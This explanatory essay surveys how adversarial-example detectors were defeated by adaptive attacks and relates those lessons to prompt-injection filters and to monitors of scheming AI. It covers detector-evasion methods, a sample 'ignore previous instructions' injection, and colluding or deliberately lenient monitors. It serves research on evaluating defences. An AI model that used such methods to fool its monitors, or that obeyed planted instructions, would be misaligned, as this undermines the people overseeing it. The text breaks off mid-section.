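# Lessons from broken adversarial-example detectors for monitors of scheming AI

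## Detectors, filters and monitors, and what it means to break one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A detector is a component that labels a model's inputs or outputs as hostile or normal, so that the system can reject the hostile ones. From about 2017, researchers published many detectors for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Many of these detectors worked in their designers' tests but failed once an attacker took them into account. Developers of language models now use components of the same design to screen the text a model reads for planted instructions, and to watch AI systems for signs that they are working against the people who run them.

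### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it in a way that a person could hardly see. They computed the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different images, a property now known as transferability.

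The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted every colour value in the photograph up or down by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the picture looked unchanged to a human.

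Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding up the products. If an attacker changes every value by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times n times the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so changes that are invisible one by one add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its changes to the score mostly cancel out. They argued that neural networks, despite their complexity, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

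In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) define adversarial examples more exactly. If a classifier gives a natural input x the label l, an adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to x but gets a different label. It is targeted if the attacker chose the incorrect label in advance. Distance is commonly measured by the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any single value.

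Researchers first tried to make classifiers label such inputs correctly. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answer for each altered image. This makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 75.28% for the most robust model on the field's public leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 2024. That model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the most robust model reaches 62.12% under attack,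 and there the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of research on attacks against machine learning, consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved.

Detecting adversarial examples looked easier than classifying them correctly. A detector only has to recognise that something is wrong with the altered picture, not work out what it shows, and the system can then refuse to answer. Carlini and Wagner write that researchers turned to detection because nobody had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly. These researchers were assuming that adversarial examples differ from natural images in some way that the attacker cannot avoid.

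### How gradient descent finds an adversarial example

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a little at a time, to lower a loss function, which measures how badly the network is doing. An attacker can use the same method to adjust the input instead, keeping the weights fixed. The attacker's loss is low when the attack succeeds, for example when the network is confident in the label the attacker chose.

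The tool is the gradient, written ∇ℓ(x): a list with one entry for each value in the picture, giving how fast the loss ℓ would rise if that value went up slightly. The simplest attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the sign of each entry and takes one step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner, explains this in words. The attacker uses the gradient to work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the loss, then shifts all the pixels at once. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the rules allow. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, each colour value can move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The budget is based on the assumption that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows, so any change of label must be the network's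 mistake.

A single step is quick but crude. The stronger version takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x(k+1) = clip( x(k) − α · sign(∇ℓ(x(k))) )

Here "clip" moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. The whole procedure is called projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better.

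Carlini and Wagner's own attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises the squared distance from the original plus c · ℓ(x′), where c is a constant that the attacker tunes by trial. If Z(i) is the network's raw score for class i and t is the target class, the loss is

ℓ(x′) = max( highest Z(i) among the other classes − Z(t), −κ )

The first term falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once the target class leads by κ. If κ is zero, the image only just crosses into the target class, while a larger κ produces an adversarial example that the network classifies with confidence.

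The same procedure works beyond image labels. A detector that computes a score by smooth arithmetic also has a gradient, so an attacker can include that score in the loss. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues did this to programs that detect malicious PDF files, lowering the detection score while keeping each file within a maximum distance of the original. They also noticed that gradient descent can lead to inputs unlike any real file, where the score means little. They therefore added a term that pulls the attack towards known harmless files, so that it evades the detector by resembling them.

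### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each item a score and flag the item as hostile if its score exceeds a decision threshold set by the operator. The true positive rate is the share of hostile items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, with one point for every possible threshold. A detector that guesses at random gives a diagonal line, and the curve of a perfect detector passes through the corner where every hostile item is flagged and no normal one is. Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The area can make a detector look better than it is, because it includes thresholds that nobody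 could use. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a filter that handles a million normal messages a day stops 10,000 of them. A detector's practical value therefore usually depends on how much it catches when false alarms are rare. Two early detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested on CIFAR-10 had to flag 40% of normal pictures to catch 70% of the adversarial ones.

The false positive rate depends only on normal traffic, which an operator can sample, but the true positive rate, and therefore the whole curve, depends on which attacks the tester chose to include. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tested a language model that reviewed the actions of another AI system. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same reviewer missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.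 The corresponding measure for the attacker is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal without being stopped. Against a classifier with a detector, an attempt succeeds only if it fools both.

### Threat models and adaptive attacks

A claim that a detector resists attack means little unless it specifies the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker knows, can do and must achieve. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could prove the designer's claim wrong. The threat model also determines what counts as a break. If a designer claims that a defence is safe against input changes up to a certain size, an attack that needs a larger change may be informative, but it does not break the defence.

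Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors used three attackers, who differ in what they know:

- The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the bare classifier.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designer trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute and relies on transferability.
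- The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters as well and can compute its gradients directly.

The last of these may look unrealistic. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, acknowledges that real attackers seldom obtain a classifier's exact parameters, but defends the assumption because it gives an upper limit on the damage. Security engineers have an older reason, Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, but Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace it and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

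A static test runs a detector on a fixed set of attacks that were designed without considering it, which is equivalent to assuming the zero-knowledge attacker. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Knowing the defence is not enough to make an attack adaptive or effective. Carlini and Wagner found that attacking with the obvious loss function often made a detector look much stronger than it was, and that a better loss defeated it. Some defences also distort their own gradients, which stalls standard attacks without making adversarial examples any rarer. The attacker then has to use another method, such as a different loss or many queries.

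Static tests measure average performance on a sample, while an attacker looks for the worst case, so they can miss failures even though they take little effort and anyone can repeat them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of showing the failure, yet an adversary who searches for it may well find it. They see no justification for studying the zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included that attacker only to show that some detectors failed even there, and later regretted not making that purpose clear. Their adaptive attacks got past all ten detectors they examined.

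### Two present uses

Prompt injection is the planting of text in material that a language model reads, to make the model follow the attacker instead of the user. For example, an assistant that sorts a person's email might open a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Rando and colleagues note that many working attacks are hand-written and blunt, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. An injection filter is a detector that screens the model's inputs for such text. As with images, the attacker is a human outsider or a program run by one, but the attacker doesn't have to keep the text close to an original. However, text is made of whole words and word fragments, which can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks. Rando and colleagues found that the best attacks on language models often came from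 human experts rather than optimisation.

Scheming is an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users do not want. For example, a coding agent might do its assigned work and quietly add a security hole. A monitor scores how suspicious another AI system's behaviour is. It can be a model or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a network's internal states. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things that overseers can examine: the system's internal activations, the reasoning text it writes before acting, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are already commonly used to monitor AI agents, with the aim of blocking an action before it does harm.

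Here the possible attacker is the AI system being monitored, and the monitor may scheme too. A trusted monitor is one that its operators judge not to be scheming, either because it is too weak or because they understand it well enough. An untrusted monitor might scheme, and could deliberately give a low score to an action it recognises as hostile. Trusted monitors tend to be less capable, so they may miss what a stronger model hides. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one frontier agent to monitor another, but operators have the least reason to assume that a frontier model is too weak to scheme. Image detectors could be fooled, but there was no risk that they would deliberately help an attacker.

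It is therefore unclear how far the results on image detectors apply to filters and monitors, and the answer may differ between the two. The attackers who broke image detectors usually had the parameters, smooth gradients and unlimited attempts, but could change each image only slightly. A prompt injector has no such limit on changes to the input, but often lacks the parameters too. A scheming model might know a lot about how its monitor works but have no chance to practise against it.

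*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that outside researchers defeated with adaptive attacks. It predicts that they will not defeat as many defences for language models, because the attacks take more resources and fewer people have the means or the incentive. If so, the lack of a published break will be weaker evidence that a filter or monitor is robust than it was for an image detector.

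## The ten detectors broken in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose ways of detecting adversarial examples, which appeared between August 2016 and April 2017. Three train a second neural network, or an extra part of the original, to recognise adversarial inputs. Three use principal component analysis, which separates the common patterns in a set of images from the rare ones. Two apply statistical tests, one blurs the image, and one adds randomness to the network.

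Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their classifiers labelled 99.4% of unaltered digits and 91.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not released their code, even when asked, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those detectors. They put their own code on a public page, *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*.

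All their attacks were targeted, and they measured the result by distortion, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures. Their attack looks for the smallest change that works, so a useful detector should force larger changes, even if every attack still succeeds. Against an undefended digit classifier, the average distortion was 2.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that equals a change of about 0.07 in each of the 784 pixels. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, it was 0.169, or about 0.003 per colour value, which is less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Distortion on CIFAR-10 can therefore increase by a large percentage and remain invisible.

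### Second neural networks

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must follow a different statistical distribution from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. If so, a network should be able to learn the difference. They trained a classifier, generated adversarial versions of its training images, and trained a new classifier with an extra class for the adversarial images. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a separate network to distinguish natural images from adversarial ones.

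In their own tests on digits, Grosse and colleagues detected more than 99% of images made with the one-step gradient attack and about 84% of those made with JSMA, an attack that changes only a few well-chosen pixels. But when they trained the extra class on one-step attacks alone, the detector learned what that attack's output looked like and caught fewer than 10% of the JSMA images. They concede in a footnote that attacks based on optimisation, which need more computation, can defeat the method.

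Carlini and Wagner first ran a static test in which they trained both detectors on images from their own, stronger attack. On digits, the detector with the extra class caught 98.5% of new adversarial images, and the one with the separate network caught 98%. On CIFAR-10, both had the high false positive rate mentioned earlier. Carlini and Wagner then attacked each detector directly.

Attacking the extra class required no new technique. The standard attack already pushes the target class's raw score above those of all other classes, and "adversarial" was now one of them, so any image that the network assigned to the target class also evaded detection. The attack succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

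With a separate detector, the attacker has two networks to fool at once. In their conference talk, Carlini and Wagner describe the remedy as adding a term for the detector to the loss. In the study they did this by merging the two networks into a single function, G, that behaves like a classifier with one extra class. Z(i) is again the classifier's raw score for class i, and D is the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector flags the image:

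G(i) = Z(i) for each ordinary class

G(adversarial) = (D + 1) · (highest Z(i))

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 10. If D is 0.5, the adversarial class scores 15, so G labels the image adversarial. If D is −0.2, the adversarial class scores 8, so G keeps the classifier's label. An image that G assigns to the target class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, and the attacker can run the standard attack on G as if it were one network.

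Many other formulas would produce the same winner. Carlini and Wagner chose this one because of the constant c, which weighs fooling the network against keeping the change small. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude between images or during a single search, no single value of c works throughout. The attack fails to change the label where the loss is too weak and changes the image more than necessary where it is too strong. G is nearly linear in the raw scores, which usually stay within about one order of magnitude. The attack on G succeeded every time, with an average distortion of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the same attacks on the two detectors raised the distortion by less than 5%.

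Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, built a detector that reads the activations in the classifier's middle layers, on the theory that an adversarial change leaves regular traces there even when nobody can see it in the picture. They were among the few designers who had tried an adaptive attack, which followed a weighted mix of the classifier's gradient and the detector's. At some weightings the detector did little better than chance, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. They then retrained the detector against attacks of this kind, generating new ones throughout training. The retrained detector judged more than 70% of images correctly at every weighting, where guessing would give 50%.

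Carlini and Wagner found that the detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against their own attack, run without accounting for the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. When they attacked the classifier and detector together through G, they defeated the detector completely. This raised the distortion by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still invisible. They describe training the detector on a fixed set of adversarial images, so this result applies to the original version, not the retrained one. It is unclear how the retrained version would have fared, because Metzen and colleagues had tested it only against the kind of attack it was trained on.

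These second networks did worst of all the designs in the study. This didn't surprise Carlini and Wagner, who saw little reason to expect that an attacker who can fool one neural network couldn't fool two. Physicists still used the design in *Shapes are not enough* (2026), training a separate network to flag adversarial versions of simulated particle collisions.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called components. The training images vary most along the first component and hardly vary along the last ones. A digit image with 784 pixels has 784 components. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reported that adversarial images have abnormal weights on the last components, which have little weight in natural images.

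Their detector divides each weight by its usual spread and then measures the variance of the last weights, which for digits means those from the 700th onwards. On digits it separated natural from adversarial images perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1. Every digit altered by the one-step attack lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for natural images. On CIFAR-10 the area was 1 for the one-step attack and 0.93 for an attack with many small steps.

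Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They added terms to the attack's loss that rise without limit as the variance approaches one standard deviation above or below the natural average. Under this constraint, their search found no adversarial digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The detector looked strong because it had a near-perfect static score and had apparently held up against an attacker who knew about it.

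Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference on digits and traced it to the pixels around the border. MNIST consists of smaller images of digits centred on a 28 by 28 grid, so these pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last components consist mostly of border pixels, and the final 74 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. An ordinary attack changes the border slightly, because nothing in its loss discourages that, and dividing even a tiny change by a spread of almost zero gives an enormous number. The detector was in effect checking whether the border had changed, which an attacker can avoid by leaving those pixels alone.

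CIFAR-10 images have no blank margin, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial versions of them. This conflicts with the good CIFAR-10 scores that Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported. The two teams used different attacks. Carlini and Wagner's searches for the smallest change that works, which is probably why it did not make the images detectably different. In their talk, they drew the lesson that researchers should separate the artefacts of one attack from properties that all adversarial examples share. The margin may also explain why the earlier adaptive attack failed on digits. The attack's added terms are logarithms defined only inside the permitted band, and a step that changed the margin could push the variance far outside that band.

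The attack that evades this detector changes only the first components of an image. Carlini and Wagner developed it against a stricter defence from *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017), which discards the later components and trains the classifier on the first few dozen. This defence is not strictly a detector, but it relies on the same supposed property, that adversarial examples need the later components. If they do, an attacker who cannot use those components should have to make much larger changes.

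Bhagoji and colleagues had tested the idea against an attacker with full knowledge, using Carlini and Wagner's own attack. At a distortion of 1.0, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 29.5%. Carlini and Wagner found a similar benefit when they trained 26 classifiers that kept between 9 and 784 components. The classifier that kept 25 was the hardest to attack, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one that kept all 784.

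The problem was that these classifiers were fully connected, meaning that every unit in the first layer reads the whole input. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and is the normal choice for images, was more accurate and harder to attack even with no defence. To check whether the network type explained the whole gain, Carlini and Wagner reduced each image to its first components, turned the result back into a picture and gave that to a convolutional network. The reduction added no robustness. Bhagoji and colleagues had also reported only a marginal gain on a convolutional network. Their percentages were correct, but they measured improvement over a weak baseline.

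The third detector in this group uses components inside the network. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) first built a classifier on the last components, much as Hendrycks and Gimpel did. It was more than 99% accurate, but they dropped it because an attacker who knew about it could remove the traces it relied on. They instead collected statistics from the outputs of each convolutional layer and passed them through a cascade of simple classifiers, one for each layer. They chose statistics without usable gradients, such as maximum values and percentiles, to block gradient attacks.

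Carlini and Wagner tested the cascade on images from their own attack, made without regard to the detector, so they did not need its gradients. The first stage caught 62% of adversarial digits and wrongly flagged 37% of natural ones. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 56% and 40%. They calculated that the whole cascade would flag 92% of natural digits and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 pictures. Those two figures depend on their reading of the design, in which the cascade flags an image if any stage does. As Li and Li describe it, the cascade flags an image only if every stage does. The detector does badly under that rule too. It would raise far fewer false alarms, but at the same threshold it could catch at most the 62% of adversarial digits that the first stage flags.

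### Statistical tests

Besides their extra class, Grosse and colleagues proposed a test for whole batches of images. It compares a batch known to be natural with one that is either all natural or all adversarial, and checks whether both come from the same distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap between the two batches' average values under any function from a chosen family. To judge whether the gap is unusually large, the tester repeatedly pools the two batches, splits them at random and recomputes the gap. Grosse and colleagues found that 50 adversarial images were usually enough for a confident result. Attacks that changed only a few pixels were harder to detect, and the test missed one of them on digits even in batches of 500.

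Their result did not carry over to an attack that makes smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner generated adversarial digits without considering the test, and the test could not tell a batch of 100 from natural digits. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images, the entire test set.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from a geometric picture. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of all possible images, and they assumed that an attack pushes an image out of that part without moving it properly into the region of the new class. They looked for this in the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, where pictures with similar content should lie close together. If the network gives an image x some label, the detector compares x with the training images that carry that label:

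density(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

Here h(x) is the list of outputs of the last hidden layer, the sum runs over the n training images s with that label, and σ sets how close two images must be to count as neighbours. Each close neighbour adds almost 1 to the sum, and each distant image adds almost nothing. This method is called kernel density estimation. The detector flags an image whose density is below a threshold, such as a "7" that resembles none of the training sevens.

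On digits this worked in a static test, so Carlini and Wagner built an adaptive attack by adding a second term to the loss:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + max( −log density(x′) − m, 0 ) )

The number m is the median of −log density over the training images. The new term is positive while the altered image looks less typical than the median training image, and zero otherwise. They ran the attack in two phases. The first found an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually caught, and the second adjusted that image until it passed. To save time, they estimated the density from 100 random training images. The attack worked, but the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice something wrong with the digit.

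Breaking the detector on CIFAR-10 did not require an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner compared each image with its nearest adversarial example and found that the adversarial one had the higher density, which the detector treats as a sign of a normal image, in 80% of cases.

Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. After one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, 92.4% of their altered CIFAR-10 images had a lower density than the originals. They had used a version of the attack that changes as few pixels as possible but may change each one drastically. Its average distortion was 2.70, roughly sixteen times the 0.169 mentioned above. Their classifier was also less accurate, at 82.6%. Either difference could matter, but whether density rises or falls evidently depends on the attack and the network, so low density cannot be a general sign of adversarial images.

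### Blurring and randomisation

The last two detectors assume that adversarial examples are fragile. An adversarial change has to push many pixels in exactly the right directions, so a small disturbance might undo it while leaving the picture's natural content intact.

In an experiment they called overly simplistic, Li and Li replaced each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. On a large collection of photographs, this put the right label among the network's top five for 73% of adversarial images, up from almost zero. Carlini and Wagner found that blurring also removed 80% of their own adversarial digits when these only just fooled the network. But averaging over small squares is the same arithmetic as one more convolutional layer. When they attacked the network with the blur as its first layer, the required distortion did not increase.

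The other method puts the disturbance inside the network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Feinman and colleagues kept it on after training, ran each image through the network many times and measured how much the answers varied:

U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

F(x) is the network's list of class probabilities on one run, and both averages are over the runs. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. The detector flags an image if U exceeds a threshold. With 30 runs per image, it caught 96% of adversarial digits from simple attacks, with fewer than 1% false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, used without regard to the detector, it caught 75% of adversarial images on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10. No other detector in the study did as well in a static test on CIFAR-10.

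Carlini and Wagner began their adaptive attack with the method that had defeated the separate networks. They built a combined function like G, but replaced the detector's score with the amount by which U exceeded the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector more often than not withstood a strong attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

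The attack had failed because U depends on the network's probabilities, whereas G had used raw scores. A network exponentiates raw scores to get probabilities, so when it is confident, the winning probability is just below 1 and a small change to the picture barely moves it. The same change can move the probability a lot when the network is undecided. The loss therefore varied by orders of magnitude, and no constant c worked across that range. As a result, gradient descent rarely found adversarial images, although many existed.

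The corrected attack leaves U out entirely. Carlini and Wagner drew K copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and added up the ordinary loss on all of them:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

The loss is lowest when every copy gives the target label by a clear margin. Each term uses raw scores, which keeps the loss on an even scale. If K is large enough, further random copies will almost certainly agree, so U is small even though the attack never computes it. This attack fooled the detector 98% of the time. On digits, the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the level people notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, which the researchers estimated was about five times the undefended figure, but the changes were still invisible.

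Feinman and colleagues, who designed the detector, had reported similar evidence in their own paper. They ran two versions of one many-step attack. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, U was higher than for the original picture in 83% of CIFAR-10 cases. When it continued well past that point, U was higher in only 4%. High variation between runs suggests that an image is close to the boundary between two classes, and an attacker can push the image further past that boundary. Feinman and colleagues therefore combined this measure with density, which did catch images from the longer attack, and the combination gave their best results. Carlini and Wagner attacked the two measures separately, so their study has no figure for the combination.

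### Attackers without the detector's parameters

The adaptive attacks described so far require the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who lack them and have to rely on attacks transferring from one model to another. Usually they split the training images in half, trained one model on each half, and checked whether attacks on the first model also fooled the second. Where the classifier and detector were separate networks, the attacker still had the classifier. With some exceptions, they ran these tests only on detectors that had passed a static test and failed an adaptive one, because an attack that works without knowledge of the detector also works for an attacker who knows about it.

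The results below are for digits.

| Detector | Attacks that transferred | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 98% | 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same test without a detector |
| Network reading inner layers | 84%, or 98% with more confident adversarial examples | 28% more for the higher rate |
| Kernel density | Successful (no rate given) | Same as with full knowledge |
| Dropout randomness | 90%, or 98% with larger changes | 15% more for the higher rate |

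In the kernel density test, the attacker had only 5% of the training images and the defender had the other 95%. Gong, Wang and Ku's detector, which used a separate network, gave the same results as the detector that used an extra class.

Keeping the parameters secret therefore protected these detectors very little. Most of the extra distortion came from transferring the attack from one network to another. Even without a detector, the distortion was 5.1 when the attacker lacked the classifier's parameters, compared with 2.05 when the attacker had them. The extra class increased the 5.1 by only 4%. Networks that learn the same task from similar data evidently make similar mistakes, whether they are classifiers or detectors. However, the attacker in these tests knew the design and the training method and, in most cases, had as many images of the same kind as the defender. The study did not test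 attackers who lacked these.

### The overall tally

Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten broken detectors added no robustness against an adaptive attack, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six were much weaker than their designers believed even when the attacker knew nothing about them but used a stronger attack than the designers had. That attack had been public since August 2016, when *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* urged designers to test their defences with it. The 2017 study repeated that advice and also recommended adaptive tests.

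Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found an intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from natural ones. Ten failures don't prove that no such property exists, but they undermine the argument of Grosse and colleagues that the difference must be detectable because the classifier gets adversarial images wrong. A classifier's mistakes show only that it has learned the task imperfectly, which doesn't give a second network trained on similar data a reliable way to recognise adversarial images.

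Carlini and Wagner called dropout randomness the only defence in the study that they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work. The evidence for it comes from CIFAR-10, since on digits kernel density forced slightly more distortion than dropout randomness (3.81 compared with 3.68). An attacker who cannot predict which units will be off has to find a change that works on many versions of the network at once. This is nearly the same task as attacking a network without knowing its parameters, and on CIFAR-10 such transferable changes need about four times the usual distortion. Randomness thus took away most of the advantage of knowing the parameters. But it could not make the attack much harder than one made without them, and even at a distortion of 1.1, a CIFAR-10 picture changes by an average of only about five steps out of 255 in each colour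 value.

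## Later detectors that passed their authors' tests

After 2017, designers began to attack their own defences before publishing them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Other researchers still broke these defences, usually within the limits the designers had set for attackers. In most of the cases below, many adversarial examples could fool the whole system, but the designers' attack had failed to find them.

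### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. It covered the nine whose designers reported robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence but had not proved it mathematically. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient, so gradient descent stalls even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, keeping to each designer's threat model. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks did not push their accuracy below what the designers had reported.

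A calculation with sudden jumps can obfuscate gradients. Buckman and colleagues replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, called a thermometer encoding. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They wrote an attack for these rows, and under it their network still labelled 50% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, or 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. In the same study, adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%. The encoding had therefore made the adversarially trained network less robust, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to prepare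 it for a stronger one.

Randomness causes a different problem for attackers, because the gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. Xie and colleagues randomly resized each photograph and padded its edges before classifying it. Their strongest attack used a small set of fixed patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random patterns at each step, a method they call expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell to 0%. Accuracy also fell to 0% for a second defence, which switched off random units much as dropout does. Carlini and Wagner had considered randomisation the most promising direction a year earlier.

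Gradients also become useless when a defence passes the picture through a long loop of network evaluations before classifying it, because the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit on its way back through the loop. The one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially had such a loop, and their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

Only one of the nine papers proposed a detector. Ma and colleagues used a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how an input lies relative to its neighbours. They had attacked the detector themselves without success and argued that it was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues found that it missed adversarial examples that the classifier labels with high confidence, even when the attacker had ignored the detector. A static test with a different attack was enough to expose the weakness, as it was for kernel density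 on CIFAR-10.

The 2018 study also lists signs that an attack has stalled. An attacker who is allowed larger changes can still make small ones, so the success rate should never fall as the limit on the change rises. With no limit, an attack should always succeed, because it can replace the picture entirely. Attacks that take many small steps should do better than those that take a single step, and attackers who know everything about the defence should do better than those who know only part. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples where gradient descent found none. If a test breaks one of these rules, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure is poor evidence that the defence works.

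### Thirteen defences retested in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them, although a few kept some robustness. They selected the defences before attacking them and reported every result. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the findings. Tramèr and colleagues say nearly all thirteen had come with an adaptive test, but in their case descriptions they name three that had not.

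These attacks needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues blame the way designers tested their defences. Many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence, or wrote a loss function that could decrease without bringing the attack closer to success.

Five of the thirteen defences include a detector. Two examine how an image reacts to noise. A third compares transcripts of speech, and a fourth checks whether a classifier's probabilities are normal for the class it predicted. The fifth consists of adversarially trained networks.

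### "The Odds are Odd": detection by adding noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) assumed that adversarial examples are less stable under random noise than natural images. The 2017 blurring detector used a similar idea but checked whether the label changed, while Roth and colleagues checked whether noise raised the classifier's raw score for the true class relative to its score for the predicted class.

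Let y be the class that the classifier gives an input x, and let i be any other class. The test compares the lead of y over i with and without noise:

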